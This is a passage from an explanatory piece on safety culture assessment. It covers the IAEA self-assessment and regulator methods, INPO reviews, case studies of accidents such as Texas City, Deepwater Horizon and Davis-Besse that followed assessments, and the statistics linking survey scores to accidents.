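The site average is (60 × 6.6 + 240 × 6.1 + 100 × 4.2) ÷ 400, which is 5.7. That is close to "agree", and the overall response rate is well above 70%. Three-quarters of the replies came from people who work during the day, which keeps the average high. A manager who saw only the bottom row would therefore miss the gap of 2.4 points between managers and shift workers. The shift workers' response rate is also below 70%, so their true average could be noticeably higher or lower.

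The shift workers' average of 4.2 is also misleading, because none of them answered 4. Of the 100 who replied, 55 answered 6 and 45 answered 2. The control-room operators gave most of the 6s, and the maintenance technicians gave nearly all the 2s.

When the team interviews twelve of the technicians, they complain that there is no engineer on site at night, so a stopped job usually has to wait until morning for one to approve a restart. The day shift then wants to know why the work is unfinished. By "back me", the technicians meant "help me". None of the twelve can remember anyone getting into trouble for stopping a job, which counts against the obvious explanation that they are afraid of punishment. The managers describe several people they have praised for stopping a job, all of them on the day shift.

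Other team members, who have not seen the interview notes, watch 20 maintenance jobs by day and 20 at night. By day, technicians voice a doubt during six jobs and call an engineer in five of them. At night they voice a doubt during seven jobs, phone the on-call engineer once and settle the other six among themselves. These are small numbers, but they fit the plant's records, which list 24 stopped jobs in the past year, only two of them at night.

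The descriptive finding might read: "At night, maintenance technicians settle doubts within the crew, because outside help is slow and stopping leaves them with unfinished work. Managers hear of few doubts from the night shift and believe there are few." The finding does not blame anyone or use the word "should".

The team now compares this with the IAEA's standard that people should stop when unsure and get advice before going on. The strength in the normative finding is that technicians notice problems and say so, and managers praise people who stop. The two weaknesses are that night crews carry on without expert advice and that managers do not learn about the doubts crews settle themselves. The team might file the first weakness under "leadership for safety is clear" and the second under "safety is learning-driven".

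If the team had started with the standard and the survey, it would probably have concluded that technicians were afraid to speak up and recommended a campaign to encourage them. But the technicians already speak up to each other, and a campaign would not make an engineer available to them at three in the morning.

### The report, the follow-up and common mistakes

The team's report explains its methods, describes the culture and lists strengths and weaknesses, with quotations that nobody can trace to a particular person. The team presents the report to senior managers in a workshop. Managers then discuss the results with everyone else, including shift workers and contractors, preferably face to face.

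The IAEA wants the team to leave specific solutions out of the report. Managers and the affected groups work them out together afterwards, because people are more committed to a plan they helped to write. In the invented plant, the technicians would probably have better ideas about night-time support than the assessors. But managers can easily ignore a report that recommends no specific action. The IAEA's version for regulators partly addresses this by including a preliminary action plan in the draft, with priorities and a way to track progress.

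In the same version, senior managers approve the draft report before other staff hear the results. This gives them a chance to soften the findings, which may call their own behaviour into question. Their duty to share the results would not prevent this, because they could fulfil it by sharing a softened report.

The team follows up 6 to 18 months later to check whether the actions were carried out and whether they worked. It also records what it would do differently next time. The IAEA suggests a full assessment every two or three years, with smaller checks in between.

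The IAEA lists a good many ways in which all this can go wrong:

- Managers do not know what they want from the study, allow too little time for it or lose interest once it starts.
- They hold it when staff are under stress or have had too many assessments already.
- The team treats it as an audit and hunts for faults.
- The team relies too heavily on one method, such as the survey, or on one striking finding.
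- Someone breaks a promise of confidentiality.
- The team produces more findings than anyone can deal with.
- Managers use the results to blame people, explain away the surprises or keep the report to themselves.
- They treat the scores as a report card and compare themselves with others.
- They respond with more training and longer procedures out of habit, or do nothing.

Doing nothing with the results may be the most damaging response, because staff who have spoken frankly and seen no result are unlikely to do it again. Using the results as a report card also discourages staff from taking part. At Plant X, 75% of the mechanical maintenance staff answered the questionnaire, compared with about 90% in most other groups. A mechanic explained that the group avoided "we scored higher than you" surveys. Ranking departments can also punish honesty, since the lowest-scoring department may have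 the frankest staff. Edmondson similarly found that better-led nursing units reported more errors.

Even the guide's own example tends towards fault-finding. The Plant X team ends with ten findings about organisational learning, none of them favourable. The findings omit the plant manager's gratitude to the mechanic who reported a mistake, although it was among the best evidence of learning in the case.

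The IAEA considers the result of a self-assessment an interpretation, "not a final truth". This should discourage a team from treating its own view as fact, but it also gives a defensive manager an easy way to dismiss any unwelcome finding. The best protection is to support each finding with evidence from several methods, such as the survey, interviews, observations and records in the invented plant example.

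### When a regulator studies itself

After Fukushima, where regulators shared the industry's belief that its plants were safe, the IAEA adapted the method for them. A regulator's work consists mainly of decisions and documents, so the IAEA tells the team to look at how people produce them. The team examines how persistently inspectors follow up an open issue, whether they dig deeper when they are uncertain, and how they decide whether to take enforcement action. A recurring remark, such as "that's typical for this licensee", counts as data because it may reveal what inspectors have stopped questioning.

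Observation is harder at a regulator than at a plant. An observer at an inspection may distract the inspectors and make them think they are being graded, and the plant will want to know why the observer is there. The IAEA suggests sitting in on meetings where the regulator makes decisions about safety. It also hopes that inspectors who have studied their own culture will be more confident in asking a plant about its culture.

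A self-assessment takes a lot of work. In the IAEA's sample plan, an eleven-person team carries out 30 interviews, 10 focus groups and 50 observations, and reads 50 documents. The leader works half-time. The other ten members each spend 40 working days on the assessment (400 person-days in total), including ten on the descriptive analysis and five on the normative analysis.

The Swiss nuclear regulator, which has about 150 employees, spent about 8,000 person-hours on a similar study completed in 2014, or roughly 53 hours per employee. The work took three years, which the project team later thought was too long, but the regulator valued the results and acted on them.

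The IAEA warns that a small regulator will get only a partial picture if it runs just the questionnaire, the cheapest method. It suggests spreading a fuller study over a longer period. If the study takes too long, however, staff lose enthusiasm and managers turn to other things.

### Checks from outside

The IAEA has offered independent assessments for decades. Its *ASCOT Guidelines* (1996) covered self-assessment and visits by a review team, and its *SCART Guidelines* (2008) described a later version of the visits. The current service, Independent Safety Culture Assessment, has had its own guidelines since 2016.

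According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, visiting experts use the same five methods and order of analysis as a self-assessment. At least two experts spend two to three weeks on the visit, meet senior managers throughout and write a detailed report with recommendations. They usually return 18 to 24 months later to check on progress.

Visiting experts have far less time than an internal team. Two experts working for three weeks provide about 30 person-days, compared with 400 in the sample plan for regulators. They therefore depend more on what their hosts show them. The IAEA also visits only when invited, and managers with the most to hide may be the least likely to invite it.

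Inspectors from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, do not need an invitation to assess safety culture, and they have a procedure for doing so at plants with serious performance problems. They use interviews, structured observations, documents and case studies to find the unwritten rules that establish "how we do things around here". They choose what to examine based on the problems they already know about. This makes it easier to explain a known failure, but they are less likely to find a new one than they would be in an open-ended study.

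American power companies set up another check of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators worldwide joined forces after Chernobyl for much the same reason. About every two years, INPO sends each US plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching and questioning people to review how well they run the plant, including its safety culture. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

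INPO does not publish its reports or ratings, but the companies' chief executives see each other's ratings at a private annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the effect in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A chief executive with a poor rating has to sit in a room with people who run the same kind of plant, know how hard the job is and could lose their own plants if that executive's plant has an accident. Pressure from these peers can be harder to ignore than a letter from a regulator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the power companies, also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

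Confidentiality makes it easier for plants to speak openly and for INPO to criticise them bluntly. It also means that people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating. In 1992 a US appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to make public the reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

INPO does much of what the IAEA tells self-assessors to avoid, since it grades plants, compares them and attaches money to the result. The comparison puts pressure on managers who might dismiss their own team's findings, but it also gives them a strong reason to look good during the two-week visit. US plants became much more reliable in the two decades after 1979, but regulation, training and equipment also changed over that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO.

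## What assessments said before and after major accidents

A self-assessment team can check its interviews against its observations, but it seldom learns whether its overall view of the plant was right. A few organisations had an accident soon after a safety culture assessment, so the assessors' findings can be compared with the accident investigators'. Some of these assessments were reassuring, while others described the danger quite well but did not prevent the accident.

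### Snorre A: a favourable survey, then a blowout

On 28 November 2004 the crew of Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, were pulling tubing out of a damaged well. The tubing acted like a piston and sucked gas up the well. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* describes how the sea under the platform "boiled" with gas. Helicopters took off most of the 216 people aboard. The 35 who remained needed power to pump heavy mud into the well, so they restarted the main generators, although one spark could have ignited the gas. They stopped the flow the next morning, when their mud tanks were almost empty.

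Staff on the Snorre A platform answered a safety culture survey in 2003, before the blowout. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares their answers with two investigations of the accident. The staff's ratings, on a five-point scale, were largely favourable, but the investigators described a very different organisation. Norway's petroleum regulator identified 28 breaches of the regulations, the earliest more than a year before the blowout. Statoil (now Equinor), which ran the platform, then commissioned a deeper study of the causes. According to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), professional objections and critical questions had not been "sufficiently welcomed", and the Snorre organisation did not understand risky operations well enough.

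The last finding helps explain the favourable survey. People who underestimate a hazard can honestly report that they give it enough attention. The Chernobyl staff might have done so if someone had asked about their electrical test. Most of the breaches were also hard to see from the platform, because 21 of the 28 occurred on land while engineers were planning the work.

The safety culture may have worsened after the survey, which would explain part of the mismatch. Lindberg notes that Statoil took over the platform in January 2003, only three years after Norsk Hydro had taken it over from the original operator, Saga Petroleum. Statoil then made organisational changes that left people unsure who was responsible for what. However, the platform's chief safety delegate blamed long-standing weaknesses and compared Snorre A to a supercharged car with its accelerator right down and too little maintenance.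 He might have told an interviewer this in 2003.

The survey may have been right about some things. The regulator praised the people who stayed aboard, and they were presumably already committed a year earlier.

Statoil reviewed other parts of the company after the Snorre blowout and found no similar weaknesses. In 2010 the regulator examined the planning of a well on another Statoil platform, Gullfaks C, and found "serious and general deficiencies" in risk management and in people's knowledge of the company's own rules, according to newsinenglish.no. These findings don't prove the review wrong, because they came five years later, but the improved training in company rules that Statoil reported in 2005 had gone to Snorre's own staff.

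### A helicopter squadron assessed weeks before its accident

In a Dutch case, the culture had much less time to change between the assessment and the accident. Researchers surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force in September 2013, and in October one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the survey with the official investigation.

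Their questionnaire was more detailed than the one on Snorre A. For each of 28 items, respondents chose which of five short descriptions best fitted their squadron. Each description matched a level of maturity, from "pathological" (lowest) to "generative" (highest), but respondents saw the descriptions unlabelled and in random order. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied. They described a fairly mature culture in which crews felt free to act on their own judgement and management trusted them to break rules for the sake of safety.

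The investigators found that the co-pilot and the commander had each noticed the light post, but neither had mentioned it. The crew turned left without clearance from the loadmaster, who should have been watching that side, and used non-standard radio calls. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the survey had inversely predicted the accident, because features it counted as mature, such as the crew's freedom to decide, were among the causes.

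That is too strong a conclusion from one accident. The researchers themselves matched the investigators' findings to the levels of maturity, and some of their matches are odd. For example, the co-pilot did not see the post as a risk, which they rated as "generative" empowerment, though it looks more like a misjudgement. The crew had also used their freedom to refuse a parking spot they considered unsafe, which was a good decision.

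The survey did contain some warnings. On one item, 32% of respondents said that people also broke rules for operational advantage. On another, 26% said that crews could refuse a risky training mission but never did. The researchers reasoned that culture is what most of a group shares, so they used the most common answer to each item. These minority answers therefore had little effect on the overall picture. A quarter of a squadron is a large group to discount, especially since a single crew can cause an accident.

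### Davis-Besse: good ratings and a corroded reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's pressure.

The US nuclear regulator had considered Davis-Besse a good performer. The plant's routine performance indicators were green, the best of four colours, but they covered things like unplanned shutdowns and the availability of safety equipment, which the slow corrosion of the reactor's lid did not affect. Staff had seen more direct signs of the corrosion. Rust particles had been clogging air filters in the reactor building since 1999, and in 2000 workers photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Staff changed the filters often but did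 not trace the rust to its source.

The regulator was also worried about cracks in plants of this type and wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, the owner, persuaded it to wait until February. The regulator's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision. FirstEnergy's investigators blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum the rules required.

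Consultants assessed the plant's safety culture in 2003, and staff in some departments gave worse answers to a survey that November than they had in the spring. When the regulator allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, it ordered independent assessments of safety culture and other areas every year for five years. In 2006 it made safety culture a more explicit part of its oversight of all US plants. Before the cavity appeared, the regulator had mostly inferred the state of the culture from the plant's results, which is circular when the purpose of assessing culture is to find trouble before it affects those results.

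### Texas City: "the brutal facts"

Three people died in accidents at BP's Texas City refinery, near Houston, in 2004, and the plant's manager, Don Parus, commissioned a study to learn the "brutal facts" about its leadership, culture and behaviour. The Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, among them 69 supervisors and members of the leadership team. It reported on 21 January 2005. On 23 March, workers restarting one of the refinery's units overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid and vapour escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

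The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes the consultants at length. Employees told them that pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing were the main causes of accidents. They blamed cost-cutting for the poor condition of equipment, and said that dangers they had reported to managers persisted because "the unit cannot come down now". The consultants also found that people habitually ticked boxes on safety forms and then forgot the risk. Workers ranked "making money" first among management's priorities and "people" last, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*.

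The Telos consultants, who had studied other sites, told Texas City managers that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Senior contractors pointed out hazards that they said they would not find at neighbouring plants. These comparisons are more informative than complaints about money and maintenance, which any large survey of an old refinery would probably turn up.

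The refinery's managers accepted all this. Parus wrote that the evidence was "strong and clear" and that he took responsibility for it. He had already objected when BP's refining executives proposed a 25% cut in the refinery's capital budget for 2005, and had got less than half of the money restored. On 15 February the refinery's managers presented the main Telos findings to two BP vice-presidents, along with the three deaths and a "D" grade for equipment availability. They asked BP to restore another $41 million, but not until the 2006 budget.

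BP's executives measured safety by personal injuries. Process safety, the prevention of rare major accidents such as explosions, can worsen while injury rates improve. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other escapes of material at BP's Texas City refinery rose from 399 to 607 a year, and the share of process safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager in charge of process safety said the fall in completed tasks followed BP's decision in 2003 to drop this measure from its bonus formula. A BP vice-president for safety said the executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving.

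Parus gave mixed messages. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, he summarised the Telos results for the supervisors but also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", that the refinery had made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, and that BP had raised their bonus scores. On 15 March, the refinery's safety plan had listed "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for the next 12 to 18 months.

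It is only partly true that the people who saw the danger had no money and those with money did not see it, because some of what was needed was cheap. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* reports that all 15 people who died were in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the equipment that released the vapour. BP's own rules called for a pre-restart review, which would have cleared non-essential people from the area, but nobody carried it out. The refinery's managers could have insisted on that review without asking BP's head office in London for anything.

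Managers could not have learned from the consultants' study which unit would explode. The best clue was in the refinery's computer records. Over five years, the liquid level had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and had stayed out of range for over an hour in nearly half. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look it up. As with the shuttle's O-rings, people had got used to a deviation that had not yet done any harm.

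Pitcher (2007) reported that BP "strongly disagreed" with the Board's findings about its culture, although it had cooperated with the investigation and promised large investments in safety.

### The Baker panel's survey

ISHN's *BP scrambles to audit and upgrade safety performance* (2005) reported that, after two more dangerous incidents at Texas City in the summer of 2005, BP agreed to set up an outside panel on its safety culture, as the Chemical Safety Board had recommended. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the panel, which surveyed about 7,450 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries, interviewed hundreds of people and reported in January 2007.

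Much like the Chemical Safety Board, the Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of process safety. The panel also used a survey to compare sites. Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a strong process safety culture. Texas City, Toledo and Whiting had the same owner and largely the same corporate policies, but the panel found a lack of trust and openness between managers and workers there. It thought Texas City and Whiting were improving.

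At Toledo, the remaining refinery, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caught fire in September 2022 and killed two workers. The Chemical Safety Board's report on the fire referred back to Texas City, according to the CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025). The fire is weak evidence that the panel could predict accidents, because fifteen years had passed, many of the staff must have changed, and with only five refineries the panel had a fair chance of being right by luck.

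### Deepwater Horizon: five weeks before the blowout

Transocean owned the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and hired it out to BP. In March 2010 Transocean had Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company, study its safety management and culture. The assessors surveyed and interviewed several hundred people on four rigs and in Transocean's offices. They were on Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March. On 20 April the well the rig was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and explosions killed 11 people.

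The national commission that investigated the oil spill published some of the results in 2011. The assessors had thought the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. But 46% of the crew surveyed felt some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt there were not always enough people to do the work safely. The assessors also warned that front-line crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not.

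The remark about hazards bears more directly on the accident than the fear of reprisals, which press coverage concentrated on. Hours before the blowout, a pressure test indicated that the well was not sealed. Transocean's and BP's people on the rig discussed the odd readings, accepted a mistaken explanation and declared the test a success, apparently out of error rather than fear. Company executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day.

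Transocean's managers had a far better excuse for waiting than Texas City's did. Five weeks was little time to change a culture, even if they had treated the results as urgent, and the results were not obviously urgent. A manager who read that a rig was relatively strong, with some fear of reprisals, would probably have planned a programme for the following year.

### NASA after Columbia

In early 2004, a year after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA hired the consultancy Behavioral Science Technology to survey its staff and help change its culture. The consultants reported that staff were strongly committed to safety in principle, but that the agency did not fully put this commitment into practice. Open communication was not yet the norm, and staff did not feel entirely comfortable raising safety concerns with managers.

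This agreed with the accident investigators, but it is weak confirmation because the investigation board had published its criticism of NASA's culture six months earlier. Most of the staff must have heard about that criticism, and their answers may partly repeat it.

The consultants then worked with managers at several NASA centres, surveyed staff again and reported improvements in early 2005. The improvements may have been real, but the firm was judging its own work, which is a good reason to have someone else measure them. That July, on the first shuttle flight since the accident, a large piece of foam again broke off the fuel tank. It missed the shuttle, and NASA did not fly another for a year. Better communication may well have helped NASA's engineers discuss the foam, but keeping it attached was a separate engineering problem.

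### Boeing: managers and staff disagree

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of safety at the company, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assembled a panel of 24 experts to carry it out. The panel visited six Boeing sites, conducted more than 250 interviews, and examined seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its February 2024 report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

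The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing had adopted the vocabulary of a good safety culture, with policies on reporting and fair treatment, but many employees did not understand what these meant for their work. Some doubted that the reporting system would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had also changed the reporting lines of employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf to shield them from pressure, but the panel was concerned that managers could still retaliate against them.

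Seven weeks before the report came out, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The experts did not investigate this accident, but it drew much more attention to their report. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Boeing delivered the plan in May 2024. It also reported that employees were submitting sharply more concerns, which could mean more trust, more problems or both.

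In June 2025 US accident investigators concluded that the bolts were missing because Boeing had failed to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. In September the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed one of those checkers to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule. If that is true, the experts were right to worry about the checkers' independence. But the violations ended in the month the report appeared, so they don't show whether Boeing has changed since.

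That autumn the FAA again let Boeing issue some of its own airworthiness certificates, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Unlike the Telos consultants, who could only advise the refinery's managers, the FAA could make Boeing's output depend on what the company did. But it had first imposed the limit because of the blown-out panel, a month before the experts reported, so a critical report on its own might have had much less effect.

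### Blind instruments and findings without an owner

Statoil and the Dutch squadron needed better assessment methods, because their questionnaires asked staff to rate things that the staff misjudged or could not see. Interviews, observation and technical records might have shown the assessors where the ratings were wrong. At Texas City, the local managers already accepted the findings, so a better questionnaire would not have helped. They needed someone with authority over both the budget and the equipment to decide, by a fixed date, which dangerous units to repair and which to shut down.

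Norway's national rail administration put a lot of effort into improvements after an assessment in 2010. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that when assessors returned in 2011, the improvements suffered from much the same organisational weaknesses they were supposed to fix. An organisation that manages change badly will probably manage a safety culture programme badly too.

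Managers also tend to turn a finding about the organisation into a programme for its workers. When Norway's petroleum regulator began requiring a sound culture of health, safety and environment, it had management and working conditions in mind. In *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, 2015), officials said that oil companies responded with compliance programmes aimed at individual attitudes and behaviour. BP had done something similar at Texas City in 2004, when it responded to two major process accidents mainly with a programme called "Compliance Delivery", which its managers had chosen partly because it cost less than new equipment.

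These cases cannot show how often assessments fail, because most of them are known only because of an accident. Suppose that assessors give good marks to 80 plants, which each have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and bad marks to 20 plants, which each have a 3% chance. On average, the plants with good marks will have 0.8 accidents a year and the plants with bad marks will have 0.6. So 57% of the accidents will follow a good mark, even though a plant with a bad mark is three times as likely to have one. Someone who studied only the accidents would wrongly conclude that a good mark meant a higher risk.

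People can make the same error with warnings. Other refineries may have received reports as alarming as the Telos report and had no accident, but few people outside those companies would have had reason to ask for them.

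## Whether survey scores track accidents, and whether culture can be changed

To test whether a poor score means a higher risk, researchers need to choose sites without knowing which will have an accident. They came close in the summer of 2010, when staff at almost every US nuclear plant answered a safety culture survey owned by INPO, the industry body. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the answers with the plants' records. Koves worked for INPO, and Morrow and Barnes for the NRC, so they could use data that outsiders seldom see.

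### Sixty-three nuclear plants

The survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant, and 48% replied. That produced 2,876 usable questionnaires from 63 plants, or about 46 per plant. One of the two missing plants had asked to be left out because it was preparing for a review of its organisation.

People rated 110 statements from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 60 and sorted them into nine factors, meaning groups of statements that people tended to answer similarly. The largest factor was managers' commitment to safety. The others were willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, the priority of safety over production, and training.

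The researchers then correlated each plant's average score with 11 measures of trouble. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which trouble falls as scores rise. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that the two have in common, so −0.3 corresponds to 9%. The table gives the correlations for eight of the 11 measures, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

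| Measure | Same year (2010) | Year after (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that pointed to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
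| Power lost in unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Plants with better scores generally had somewhat less trouble. Thirteen of the 22 correlations for the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Morrow and colleagues thought the links tended to be stronger in the year of the survey than in the year after, but the overall score's 11 correlations for each year average −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. The individual correlations are rough because 63 plants is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with shutdowns in 2011 runs from about −0.02 to −0.49.

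The results for 2010 can't show whether low survey scores or poor plant performance came first, because that year's records include months before the survey. Staff may rate their managers lower because their reactor has already shut down unexpectedly that year. The results for 2011 are better evidence, but a badly run plant will probably still be badly run a year later, and the researchers did not adjust for each plant's earlier performance.

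More people took safety concerns to the NRC from plants where staff reported less of a questioning attitude, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggested that staff at these plants may be less confident that their plant will deal with problems. Personal responsibility was the least useful factor because nearly everyone agreed that raising concerns was their own job. The average score was 6.54 out of 7, which left little variation between plants to correlate with other measures.

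None of the 11 measures counts nuclear accidents, so a survey whose scores predict unplanned shutdowns may still miss a danger like the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Injuries in other industries

Researchers have studied injuries far more often than reactor shutdowns. Several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses, which average the findings of many studies and give larger ones more weight. Sharon Clarke published an early one in 2006. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) separated studies of individuals from studies of whole groups. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) also separated injuries that happened before the survey from those that happened after it.

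| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | −0.33 or −0.35 (later papers quote both) |
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of climate and accidents | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's shared view and its accidents | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's earlier injuries and its climate | −0.29 |
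| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate and its later injuries | −0.24 |

Correlations are probably stronger for groups partly because averaging evens out individual moods, and partly because a group has more injuries to count than one person does. Christian and colleagues also found that climate correlated at about 0.5 with safe behaviour, such as following procedures. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), which covered 203 samples from several industries, found that the job demands most closely tied to safety differed by industry. Of the things that helped people, a supportive environment mattered most in every industry. A newer meta-analysis, *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019), examines what shapes climate and relies on these older reviews for the link between climate and safety outcomes.

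Most of the older studies asked about current climate and counted past injuries. Clarke treated them as another way to measure how climate affects injuries, but Beus and colleagues argued that they measure how injuries affect climate. Someone who sees a colleague break an arm, for example, may well think less of the company's safety rules afterwards. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, but they called the difference very small, and the uncertainty around the two figures overlaps almost completely. Clarke had found the reverse. The safest reading is that each affects the other and that nobody knows which effect is larger.

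Staff perceptions of managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries better than overall safety climate did. The correlation was −0.30 and fairly consistent across ten studies. Results for overall climate varied so much that in some workplaces the true correlation could be zero or even slightly positive, meaning that a better climate went with more injuries.

Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin studied hospital staff over five years to see how climate relates to accidents. According to Morrow and colleagues' summary, a group's climate predicted how motivated people were to work safely, motivation predicted behaviour, and safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the next year. Climate did not directly predict the next year's accidents, as one would expect if each of these relationships is weak.

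### How the figures could mislead

A gloomy employee may rate the company badly and also remember more accidents, which would create a correlation within a single questionnaire. Christian and colleagues checked for this by comparing results based on staff's own accounts with results based on official or medical records. The correlation was stronger with records, at −0.20 compared with −0.13 for individuals and −0.42 compared with −0.21 for groups, although the last figure comes from only two samples. Gloominess therefore does not seem to explain the link between survey scores and injuries. It may explain much of the stronger link with safe behaviour, since 30 of the 31 samples of individuals relied on people's reports of their own conduct.

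Official records have a different weakness, which is underreporting. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because people fear punishment or losing a bonus. Suppose one factory has 10 injuries and another has 20, but staff at the second are more afraid to report them. Both might record eight and look equally safe. If people are more afraid to report injuries where the safety climate is poor, the true link between climate and injuries is stronger than the published one.

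Some questionnaires make the link between scores and accidents look stronger than it is. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires with more irrelevant questions correlated more strongly with past injuries. Half of the questionnaires they judged to contain such questions asked how risky the job was. A roofer can truthfully answer that the work is dangerous and is more likely than a clerk to get hurt, however well the company handles safety.

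Organisations can also refuse to let researchers in. If the worst-run ones do, the rest will vary less than the industry as a whole, which usually weakens a correlation. The nuclear study largely avoided this by covering 97% of US plants, but about half the people it approached did not reply.

The largest problem is that a meta-analysis of injuries such as cuts and falls is weak evidence about disasters such as explosions. BP's executives had misjudged safety at Texas City because they relied on injury rates, and at the US nuclear plants, culture scores had almost no correlation with staff injuries in the year of the survey.

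### Why major accidents are too rare to compare

Suppose that researchers give 50 sites good marks and another 50 bad marks, and that the marks are right. The sites with good marks have one major accident per 1,000 site-years, and the others have two. The researchers then wait ten years, which gives them 500 site-years in each group. They should expect 0.5 accidents in the safer group and 1 in the riskier group. If accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of *k* accidents when *m* are expected is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!, which gives these results:

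| Accidents in ten years | Safer group | Riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| One | 30% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

Over ten years, the safer group has fewer accidents than the group with twice the risk only 47% of the time. The groups tie 35% of the time, usually because neither has an accident, and the safer group has more accidents 18% of the time. If neither group has had an accident, a manager cannot tell from the accident records which one is more dangerous.

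The researchers would need about 23,000 site-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary 5% significance test. With 50 sites in a group, that would take about 460 years. Managers, staff and equipment would also change during that time, which would defeat the purpose of waiting. Even for injuries, Beus and colleagues found that surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods.

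Researchers therefore count smaller failures. If each major accident in both groups came with a hundred lesser ones, researchers could detect the difference at the same 100 sites in under five years. This method works only if small and large failures have the same causes, which is more plausible for a chemical leak and an explosion than for a twisted ankle and an explosion.

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) compared 7,728 employees' answers to 12 survey questions with spills, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after. The employees worked at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. The worst category of incident, which included property damage above $150,000, was too rare to include.

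Sites where staff agreed that "we do a good job of routine housekeeping" had fewer of the more serious spills the following year (a correlation of −0.42) and fewer small fires. But answers to the question closest to stop authority, about whether operators could act at once and shut down if safety devices failed, had almost no relationship with spills. One possible reason is that staff see every day whether a site is tidy, but many may never have had to find out whether they could shut it down.

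These results are suggestive at best. Only seven of the 96 correlations for spills and related incidents were significant, and chance would produce about five. Six of the seven came from two questions, about housekeeping and about correcting problems promptly, which makes chance a less likely explanation. None of the questions predicted the number of near misses in this category. One reason may be that careful sites, like Edmondson's better-led nursing units, report more of what goes wrong. Reactor shutdowns are a better measure in this respect because a plant can hardly fail to report one.

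### Changing what supervisors talk about

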